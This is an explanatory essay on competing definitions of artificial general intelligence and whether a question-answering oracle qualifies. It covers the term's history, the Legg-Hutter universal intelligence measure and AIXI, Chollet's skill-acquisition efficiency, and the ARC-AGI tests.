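# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether a system that only answers questions qualifies

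## Where the term came from and what an oracle is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad ability at or above a human standard. Researchers agree on roughly that much, but differ over how broad the ability must be, which humans set the standard and what to measure. Public announcements seldom clarify this. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that when executives of OpenAI and Nvidia said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither said which definition they were using.

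A less familiar disagreement is over whether an AGI must be able to act. A system that answers every question as well as the best expert in the subject, but does nothing else, such as sending emails or buying things, is usually called an oracle. Some definitions of AGI include oracles, some exclude them, and many don't address the question.

### Narrow and general AI

The opposite of AGI is narrow AI, a system that performs well in only one domain. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the book that gave the field its name, Pennachin and Goertzel list chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem proving as typical domains, and acknowledge that some narrow programs perform extremely well in theirs. The phrase "narrow AI" is a little older than the book; Goertzel (2007) thought it came from the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

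Breadth is different from skill. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them for an open-ended range of things. On that view, AGI arrived some years ago. Agüera y Arcas also complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains.

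For the early researchers, a "general" system needed only the potential to solve a problem in any domain, given the right experience. Critics sometimes attack AGI as the fantasy of a machine that can solve every problem, but no research project has ever proposed that, according to Wang (2007), *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that Pei Wang still updates. People aren't fully general either. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is set in a familiar social situation.

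### How the term arose

Early AI researchers wanted to build a thinking machine with general intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry dates the official start of the field to a summer conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. An early program called General Problem Solver broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. It could solve puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but it learned nothing, and Pennachin and Goertzel do not count such puzzles as general problems. Expectations still stayed high, and in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

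Most researchers then turned to other work because the problem was so difficult. Wang dates this change to the 1970s and 1980s, when the mainstream began building programs for particular domains. Ben Goertzel, who later did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered a "nutcase".

The earliest reported use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). It argued that self-replicating molecular factories, or a military industry run entirely by advanced AI, would make a standoff between equal powers unstable. Mark Gubrud, who was at the University of Maryland, wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, which may be why AI researchers did not notice. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence"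 to mean machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They had to be able to replace people in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft, analyzing intelligence or planning a battle, but did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

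*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes this definition without the words "industrial or military". The omission makes the definition look more modern than it was.

The term in use today has a separate origin. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of chapters by researchers who still pursued the old aim. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for title suggestions in "2002 or so" and getting "Artificial General Intelligence" from Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give the year as 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The two dates can be reconciled, since Wang says work on the collection started in 2001, and Voss (2002), in a chapter summary dated August 22, calls the forthcoming book *Real AI: New Approaches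 to Artificial General Intelligence*. The phrase was therefore in use by the summer of 2002, though still as a subtitle. The book came out at the end of 2006 with a 2007 copyright date, not in 2005 as Goertzel remembers.

Peter Voss gave a slightly different account in an interview with Intel, saying that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the name together. Goertzel's account is probably more reliable, because he gives away credit he might have claimed, and he told it the same way to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*.

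Among the titles the editors rejected, "real AI" was Goertzel's private term, but he thought it too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI. Kurzweil's "strong AI" implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed an odd description of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the common ability that psychologists believe IQ tests measure. Goertzel never liked the phrase much and concedes that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general".

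AGI was a new name for an old goal. Pennachin and Goertzel call it "the original focus of the AI field", and Wang reports that for many of these researchers AGI means AI in its original sense, with the "G" added because narrower work had taken over the name "AI". A workshop followed in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and a yearly conference began in 2008. Goertzel wanted the meetings open to every approach, and he told Muehlhauser that earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one favored method. That openness helped build a community but left it without a shared definition.

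### Models, harnesses, agents and oracles

A model is the trained part of an AI system. It takes an input, such as a passage of text, and produces an output. On its own, it does nothing between inputs. A harness is the program around the model that gives it memory, tools and repeated turns. Burnell and colleagues observe that a modern system usually has standing instructions and tools as well as a model, can often change its surroundings, and may call on other AI systems.

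The harness can greatly affect a model's score. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model of September 2026, scored 62.7% with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without instructions in words. With a harness that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%. For reasons like this, Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is awkward, because the intelligence credited to a model then depends on what someone has built around it.

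Loosely, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes in an environment, though philosophers and computer scientists have stricter definitions. An oracle is a system whose only output is answers to questions. The difference shows in ordinary requests, for example when someone's washing machine has stopped with water in the drum and they want it working by the weekend.

The oracle replies that the error code points to a blocked drain filter, explains how to clear it, and suggests what to ask a repairer if that fails. It then stops and leaves any phone call to the owner. An agent with the same knowledge might contact three repairers, compare their prices, book the Thursday appointment and put it in the owner's calendar. If the repairer cancels on Wednesday, the agent books another one without waiting for a new question.

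Both systems could contain the same model. The owner could make up most of the difference by doing whatever the oracle recommends and reporting back, "they're full until Monday, what now?" The machine would get fixed in much the same way, with a person in place of the harness.

The term "oracle" describes what a system outputs, while "non-agentic" means that someone built or trained the system not to pursue goals in the world. An oracle can still be agentic, because it might have goals and pursue them only through its answers.

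### Four test cases

We can compare definitions by applying them to four imaginary systems. All four give expert-level answers in every subject, so none can fail to meet a definition for lack of knowledge.

The restricted agent can act in the world but is permitted only to answer, and this is the one way it differs from an ordinary agent. It could book the repairer if its operators had not switched that off.

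The trained predictor produces the same kind of output as the restricted agent but differs in its training. Its developers trained it only to predict and answer, so nobody had to switch off a capacity for action. It has persistent memory, meaning that it keeps information from one session or question to the next, so it will recall last month's trouble with the filter. People still disagree about whether developers could reach expert level in every subject this way without producing an agent, but the case supposes that they have.

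The memoryless predictor is the same system except that its memory is erased after each answer. It knows just as much about washing machines, but the owner has to explain the problem again every time.

The predictor in a loop is the trained predictor, with its memory, inside a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next action, carries out the reply and returns the result. The program is the only addition, and the model is not retrained. The model is still an oracle because it only answers questions, but the whole system is not, because it books the appointment.

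| Case | Trained to act? | Keeps memory? | What happens to its replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted agent | Yes | Not specified | A person reads them; its operators forbid anything more |
| Trained predictor | No | Yes | A person reads them |
| Memoryless predictor | No | No | A person reads them |
| Predictor in a loop | No | Yes | A program carries them out and reports back |

### What a definition can settle

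Three questions about these systems need separate answers: what AGI means, whether a system that only answers questions can qualify, and how human-like a system's abilities must be. Answering the first two does not settle the third. The memoryless predictor can advise a surgeon but cannot remember a name from one question to the next, which a small child can do, and someone has to decide whether that lapse counts against it.

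A definition of AGI can specify a unit of measurement (tasks, jobs, problems, mental abilities), a standard that the system has to reach, and a position on autonomy. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed to the need for the first two in 1976, when he wrote that intelligence means nothing without a frame of reference. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints the passage beside a sample of rival definitions. Of the three elements, authors most often leave out the position on autonomy.

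The field's founding texts differ on whether AGI requires self-control. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, the 2007 book required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", along with the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new kinds. Pennachin and Goertzel's opening chapter goes further, describing a program that runs itself and has its own worries and feelings. The trained predictor would have trouble meeting either description, however good its answers. In the *Introduction* to a later collection on the foundations of the field, Wang and Goertzel roughly define AGI research by general-purpose capability and the ability to generalize to new areas, without mentioning self-control. Goertzel helped write both accounts, so the omission need not reflect a change of mind, but it does change which systems qualify.

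Voss's summary also uses the word "autonomously", but to describe how a system acquires knowledge and skills. A system could teach itself a great deal and still only answer questions, so a requirement of autonomy may concern learning, action or both.

A definition that doesn't mention autonomy can still exclude an oracle through its unit of measurement. Gubrud's definition doesn't mention autonomy, but its unit is the phase of an industrial or military operation, and an oracle could do only some of his examples on its own. It could analyze intelligence data or plan a battle, but it couldn't fly an aircraft unless somebody connected its answers to the controls, which would turn it into the predictor in a loop.

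## Intelligence as success across all environments

Gubrud compared machines with people at industrial and military operations. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, chose the broadest set of situations they could find, namely all those that a computer could in principle simulate. Shane Legg had suggested the name AGI a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter had developed a mathematical theory of the ideal agent.

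Legg and Hutter began with psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, most of which described an individual pursuing a goal in partly unknown surroundings. They condensed these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula that scores any system without using humans as the standard.

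### The formula

In their framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time.

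The score, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the policy, the agent's rule for acting. Given the whole history of observations, rewards and actions, it supplies a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, the corresponding rule on the other side. Given the same history, it supplies a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
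- V(π, μ) is the expected value, meaning the total reward that the policy collects in that environment on average. Each reward is a number from 0 to 1, and no environment may pay more than 1 in total, so V also lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the "reference machine".
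- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program.
- E is the set of all environments that respect the limit on reward and whose probabilities a program can calculate.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long irregular string usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

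Since E is infinite, its members cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. They point out that IQ tests already rely on it. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty, because a very complex environment might give full reward whatever the agent does.

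The formula gives narrow AI a low score. Deep Blue scores low despite its superb chess because chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue could do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that only records which action has earned the most reward after each observation would score higher than Deep Blue.

### Ideal prediction and ideal action

The weights come from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method for predicting how a sequence continues, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It considers every program that would print the sequence so far, gives a program of n bits the weight 2^(−n), and adds up the weights of the programs that predict each possible next symbol. If the program for the even numbers is thirty bits shorter than the program for the polynomial, 10 gets about a billion times as much weight as 58. Each new symbol rules out the programs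 that predicted a different one.

In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) derives a strong guarantee for Solomonoff induction. If a rival predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, its total advantage over Solomonoff induction, measured in bits of prediction error, stays below 1,000 however long the sequence is. Young also notes that language models learn from a whole dataset before they predict anything, while Solomonoff induction treats each sequence by itself. Adding a stage that learns from a dataset gives the same class of predictors, so the theory can serve as an ideal for the trained predictor too.

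Unlike a forecaster's guesses, an agent's actions change what it will see next. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) therefore combines Solomonoff induction with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions for the best total result, to define an ideal agent called AIXI. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) traces sequential decision theory to John von Neumann and Richard Bellman. At every step, AIXI weights all computable environments by their simplicity and their fit with its history. It then calculates the total reward to expect from each available action, assuming that it acts as well as possible afterwards, and takes the action with the highest total.

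AIXI adds planning to prediction. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at a playground slide can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for no reward. After climbing, it slides down and receives sixteen times the reward it would have received for resting on that turn. An agent that looks only at its next reward never chooses to climb. AIXI would climb, and it would also try unfamiliar actions whenever it expected the knowledge to bring more reward later. A perfect predictor could describe everything that would happen on the slide, but something else would have to use that description to choose an action.

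That extra part may be fairly small. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite recent work showing that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. They suggest that a similar design using today's models would have planning and decision-making software around a large trained predictor, which is roughly the predictor run in a loop.

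AIXI has the highest possible weighted average score, Υ, by construction, but a specialist can still beat it in the specialist's own environment.

### A toy example

An example with three environments shows how the formula treats an oracle. Suppose the shortest program that describes the question-answering environment is 2 bits long, and the shortest programs for the sequence-forecasting and device-control environments are 3 bits each. The environments then have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

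A full agent earns 0.9 in each environment, so its score is (1/4 × 0.9) + (1/8 × 0.9) + (1/8 × 0.9) = 0.45. The weights add up to one half, so no system could score more than 0.5.

An answer-only system also earns 0.9 for answering and forecasting, but only 0.1 with the device, which occasionally does the right thing when nobody is operating it. Its score is (1/4 × 0.9) + (1/8 × 0.9) + (1/8 × 0.1) = 0.35. This is 0.10 less than if it had earned 0.9 with the device too, because it loses 0.8 of reward in an environment with a weight of 1/8.

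Removing actions can never raise the best attainable score, because a system with more actions can still follow any answer-only policy by leaving its other actions unused. A particular system can still improve when it loses an action that it uses badly. An agent that kept breaking the device and earned nothing there would score 0.3375, and removing its access to the controls would raise its score to 0.35.

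A lower score does not by itself disqualify a system as a general intelligence, because Υ is a continuous scale and the formula doesn't define where general intelligence begins. A yes-or-no answer requires adding a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 both systems qualify, and with 0.4 only the full agent does.

### Oracles as agents with few actions

The formula measures only policies, so anything it can measure counts as an agent. Legg and Hutter allow π to be almost anything, including a program that prints the digits of a number or a person pressing keys. An oracle is then an agent whose actions are its answers. Genewein and colleagues likewise describe a question-answering system in a persistent world as an agent that acts through text. The framework therefore can't be used to decide whether an oracle is an agent, because that is already one of its assumptions.

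The definition also ignores how a system works internally. Critics of behavioral tests have imagined a machine that answers everything from a huge stored table. Legg and Hutter reply that they would not care, provided the machine succeeded across a wide range of environments. By the same reasoning, the restricted agent and the trained predictor get the same score if they give the same answers and have the same memory. If the operators lifted their ban, the restricted agent's toy score would immediately rise from 0.35 to 0.45, although it would have learned nothing new.

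The trained predictor has a further difficulty when performance is summed across all environments. It can collect reward without wanting it, and it does well wherever correct answers are rewarded. But in many other environments, an agent has to learn from the rewards what earns them, and a system that keeps answering truthfully regardless will do badly. Legg and Hutter concede that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having any objective, but they set the possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence.

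Forgetting also lowers the memoryless predictor's score. Legg and Hutter compare several simple learners and conclude that a longer memory generally brings a higher score. One of their environments rewards the agent only when its move differs from its previous one. A system that follows a fixed rule, forgets its last move and sees the same blank observation each time will repeat itself and get no reward. If the sequence in the toy example arrives one term at a time, and forgetting the earlier terms cuts the forecasting reward to 0.5, the memoryless predictor scores 0.30.

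The score of the predictor in a loop depends on whether the harness counts as part of the agent or part of the environment. If it is part of the agent, the whole system can control the device, and it scores 0.45, provided its replies work as well as the full agent's actions. If the harness is part of the environment, the policy is still the trained predictor's, and the score remains 0.35.

| System | Answering (1/4) | Forecasting (1/8) | Device (1/8) | Score |
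|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Restricted agent (with memory) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Trained predictor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Memoryless predictor | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Predictor in a loop, harness included | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The toy example probably makes the gap between oracles and agents look clearer than it is. In the formalism, an action is only a symbol, and E includes environments in which a written answer opens a valve or moves money. An oracle can earn reward in those environments, and it loses reward only where text has no effect.

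### Nobody can compute the score

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can calculate Υ. Legg and Hutter accept this and reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but the definition is still useful, and statisticians check for many of them. Similarly, one could test an agent on a large sample of environments and weight the results.

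That has proved hard to do well. Legg and Veness (2011) warned in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test this way was "not straightforward". *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which is about the energy efficiency of AI, avoids the problem by replacing the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. The result has the same form as the toy example, and someone has to choose the tasks.

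Another approach is to replace K with Kt, a measure proposed by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Kt is computable because it adds the logarithm of a program's running time to the program's length. José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague used Kt in 1998 to build the C-test, a set of letter puzzles with calculated difficulties. For example, the series a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9.

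*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) updates the test by using a language model as the reference machine. A "program" is now a phrase in ordinary language. Its complexity depends on the probability the model assigns to the phrase and on how much text the model must generate to carry it out. For example, the phrase "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" produces a sequence that begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". Twelve language models took the test, and their success fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. This is good evidence that the theory can predict difficulty, at least for puzzles of this kind.

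However, the C-test, the most practical relative of Legg and Hutter's measure, tests prediction and leaves out the abilities that an oracle lacks. An oracle can therefore take it without a handicap. Even the memoryless predictor can take it, because each question contains everything needed to answer it. Legg and Hutter had criticized the original C-test for leaving out these abilities, arguing that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

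### The choice of reference machine

K(μ) depends on the reference machine, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Switching to another universal machine (one that can run any program) changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. For prediction, this bound is usually reassuring enough. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that the probabilities from any two such machines stay within constant factors of each other, and that theorists in this field prove only results that hold for all of them.

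A constant factor can be enough to change how agents rank by score. Suppose a different machine weighted the device environment at 1/4 and question answering at 1/8. A mediocre agent that earns 0.6 in every environment would score 0.30 on either machine. The answer-only system scores 0.35 on the first machine and 0.25 on the second, so it outranks the mediocre agent only on the first.

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some universal machine, even if the policy is to do nothing. They construct the machine to give enormous weight to a trap, an environment that behaves like an ordinary world while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again after the first departure from it. Conversely, an AIXI built for a rigged machine can score close to the minimum on an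 ordinary one. An answer-only system is a computable policy, so some reference machine puts it near the top of the scale.

Bad starting weights do more harm to an agent than to a predictor. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it can detect its mistakes. But if an agent wrongly expects an action to lead to a trap, it can avoid that action indefinitely and never learn its actual effect.

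One reply is that rigged machines are artificial and that a simple, natural machine would behave better. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But "natural" is hard to define. Leike and Hutter report that one attempt, which ranked machines by how easily they simulate one another, failed because no stable ranking exists. A rule requiring a short translation to or from a standard machine would still leave someone to choose the standard, and it might not exclude much. A rigged machine can make AIXI obey a prescribed policy whenever its expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum, and running the ordinary machine's programs on that rigged machine takes only about ten extra bits.

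A different repair is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can help when a bad choice of weights keeps AIXI from learning the best behavior. This doesn't fix the definition, because the scores still depend on the machine.

Hernández-Orallo's solution is to choose the reference machine openly. With a language model as the reference machine, whatever is familiar in human culture counts as simple, so a list of English kings and queens has a short description. This abandons the goal of a measure free of human bias, but it gives the scores a definite meaning. Leike and Hutter call the original measure "entirely subjective". "Relative" may be fairer, since the choice of machine determines the ranking, but a claim about a system's universal intelligence is still incomplete unless it includes that choice.

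### Environments that nobody cares about

Legg and Hutter include all computable environments because any smaller set would reflect the culture or species of whoever picked it. Most of these environments have nothing to do with human life, so success in them may seem a poor guide to whether a system is useful or impressive. Legg and Hutter admit that people might not do especially well across them, because much of the human brain is specialized for the human senses.

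*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight. If simple environments do not deserve most of the weight, the formula loses its justification for the particular weights it uses.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could keep only tasks "of current and future human interest", or keep all tasks but give these more weight. They warn that strictly excluding other tasks would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a definition covering all problems cannot be satisfied, since no program can solve some of them, while the content of a definition covering a chosen set depends entirely on the choice. The first objection does not apply to Legg and Hutter, who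 ask for a high average rather than success at everything, but the second applies to any narrowed version of their measure.

The choice of weights is decisive for oracles. The answer-only system lost 0.10 because the device had a weight of one eighth. Weights based on what people want done could make that loss much larger or much smaller, depending on how many of those tasks require only an answer.

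### A loose grounding for AGI

*From AGI to ASI*, a recent paper by Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, uses the measure in a way it describes as "not literal". It adopts the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, with AIXI at the far end, and argues that this makes a precise threshold for AGI unnecessary. Its working definition of AGI requires roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks.

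They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained model. AIXI is a method of learning that starts with no data, so the trained model would have an advantage from the expert knowledge it gained in training. A fair comparison would either set AIXI against the model's design and training method together, or give AIXI the model's training data first.

Genewein and colleagues add that a real system's abilities may be very uneven by human standards even if the scale is smooth. A single total does not show this unevenness. In the toy example, a system that earned 0.7 in all three environments would score 0.35, the same as the answer-only system that can barely affect the device.

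## Intelligence as efficient learning of new skills

Legg and Hutter's measure gives a table of stored answers and a quick learner the same score if they collect the same reward. François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, thinks a measure of intelligence should distinguish the two. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can get a system to any level of skill at a task they know about in advance by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. So he defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", meaning how much skill a system gains on unfamiliar tasks relative to what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had.

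### The formula

With some simplification, the formula is:

Intelligence = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

- Skill is the level that the system reaches on fresh examples of a task once practice has ended.
- Generalization difficulty is how much those fresh examples demand beyond what practice called for.
- Priors are whatever the system contained before practice that helps with this task.
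- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice.

The full version also gives more weight to tasks that people value and averages over the courses of practice a system might go through.

Chollet measures the last three quantities by program length, the same Kolmogorov complexity that Legg and Hutter use for environments. To find the generalization difficulty, take the shortest program that gets everything right in practice and the shortest program that performs well enough afterwards. If the second is 100 bits long, and it takes 30 bits of further instructions to turn the first into the second, the difficulty is 0.3. If the practice program already works well enough, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score. (Chollet's prose calls this number the share of the solution that practice explains. His formula gives the share that practice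 leaves unexplained, which must be what he means.)

For example, a program that practices on one make of washing machine may need only a list that matches error codes to parts. The list works perfectly for that make but is useless for a make without codes. Chollet accepts that this seems to clash with Occam's razor, which Legg and Hutter relied on. He explains that the shortest program that fits the past leaves out anything not needed to fit it, including things that would have helped later.

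Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.9 at finding faults in an unfamiliar machine, a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Neither has any useful priors, and each example counts as one unit of experience. The first system needed 10 examples, so it scores (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.045. The second needed 10,000 and scores 0.000045. Both would do equally well on a final exam, but by Chollet's measure the first is a thousand times more intelligent. If the first system's developers had built in knowledge worth another 9,990 examples, the two scores would be equal.

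The number of examples a system sees is only an approximation of its experience. The full formula defines experience as the information about the solution that the data contain and the system does not yet have. A repeated example therefore adds nothing if the system learned its content the first time, but counts again if it did not. Knowledge that a language model brings from its training to a new task counts as priors. Nobody can compute the exact score, for the same reason that nobody can compute Υ.

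### Tasks that matter to people

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds because he thinks human intelligence is specialized. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but could not cope with the surface of Venus. Chollet therefore limits the scope of his definition to tasks that matter to people and uses human performance as the reference.

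Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that an intelligence limited to human tasks isn't general, and call the definition inconsistent. This is mostly an objection to the word "general", and Chollet had already conceded that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Their view is closer to his than the objection suggests, because they prefer definitions based on learning to definitions based on performance. They argue that speed of adaptation is a definite thing to measure, while the list of things a system should be able to do is endless.

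*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) infers from Chollet's definition that a more intelligent system must also be more general. This holds only if the scope of tasks is broad, since a system could learn card games very quickly and be unable to learn anything else.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a more serious doubt, that efficient learning may be only one sign of intelligence. Ordinary usage supports this. An elderly judge who now learns slowly but reasons superbly from long experience would score badly on the formula, yet few people would call the judge unintelligent. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) goes further and treats learning efficiency and performance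 as different quantities, so a system can rank high on one and low on the other without contradiction.

### What a store of good answers lacks

Chollet separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it produces. A skill program is frozen, so it may adapt to new situations within its own task but cannot take up a different one. In one of his examples, the method that trains a neural network to play a game is the intelligent system, and the finished network is a skill program. A store of good answers, however large, is also a skill program.

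Another of Chollet's examples is much more favorable to oracles. A program that takes a puzzle and writes a second program to solve it counts as an intelligent system, although its only output is the second program. By the same reasoning, an oracle could acquire the skill of controlling a device by writing the control software for someone else to run. Chollet's framework covers learning from a teacher as well as by exploration, so a system that only answers questions can get its experience from examples that people give it.

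Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment while its knowledge and resources are insufficient. The system has limited computing power, and new problems can arrive at any moment, need an answer in time, and concern things it has never met. AIXI does not meet this definition because its computation is unlimited. A store of answers does not meet it either, because it has no way to fill any gaps in its knowledge, and if it had no gaps, its knowledge would not be insufficient. An oracle could qualify if it revised its beliefs in response to questions and corrections, because conversation is a kind of experience.

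Michael Timothy Bennett also starts from adaptation, but in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) he describes an AGI as an artificial scientist. A scientist's work is to find out what nobody knows yet, which a store of existing answers doesn't contain. Whether an oracle could do this work depends on the science. Mathematics can be done entirely in text. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude. In chemistry, an oracle could choose the experiment and interpret the result, but someone else would have to mix the chemicals.

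### Puzzles that need one reply

Chollet published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, up to 30 cells on a side. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with red. The puzzles require no language or school learning, only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which covers objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the idea that some things have goals. Chollet designed the test to keep priors and experience the same for every solver, so that differences in skill would reflect differences in intelligence.

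People find the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the 2025 competition, says that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private set and together solved all of it. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs longer chains of reasoning. People spend about 300 seconds on one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds in the original test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third test.

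Machines took years to catch up. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the original private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2025, the winner on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that the 2026 competition winner reached 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 with a program that can run offline.

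An oracle is at no disadvantage on either test, because each question contains all the examples and the answer is a single grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page says these tests measured "passive fluid intelligence". Psychologists use "fluid intelligence" to mean reasoning about new problems, as opposed to using existing knowledge.

The high scores are weaker evidence of intelligence than they look. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, it didn't mention ARC-AGI in the prompt or explain which number stood for which color. The model still used the correct colors in its reasoning, so its training data probably included a lot of ARC material. The foundation suspects that developers have trained their models, deliberately or not, on very large numbers of similar puzzles. Chollet's formula puts such training in the denominator, which lowers the score, but the percentage of puzzles solved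 isn't adjusted for it.

### A test that needs moves

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and must find out by experiment, then plan a way through a series of levels that build on one another.

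The foundation scores each level by dividing a human baseline number of moves by the number the system makes, then squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for the level and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and thinking between moves doesn't affect the score. Moves play roughly the role of experience in Chollet's formula, so this test is closer to his definition than the earlier two. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. Each game also had to be new, both within the test and in the history of video games.

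A system that gives one answer and stops cannot play, but the language models in the foundation's own results play only by replying to messages. Each model is instructed that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and that it should reply with an action. A program carries out the action and returns the new picture with the model's last reply, which is the same arrangement as the predictor in a loop. A person could replace the program by asking the model which key to press and telling it what happened. So although the foundation describes exploring and choosing goals as parts of "agentic intelligence", the test does not show that oracles lack a kind of intelligence that the earlier tests missed.

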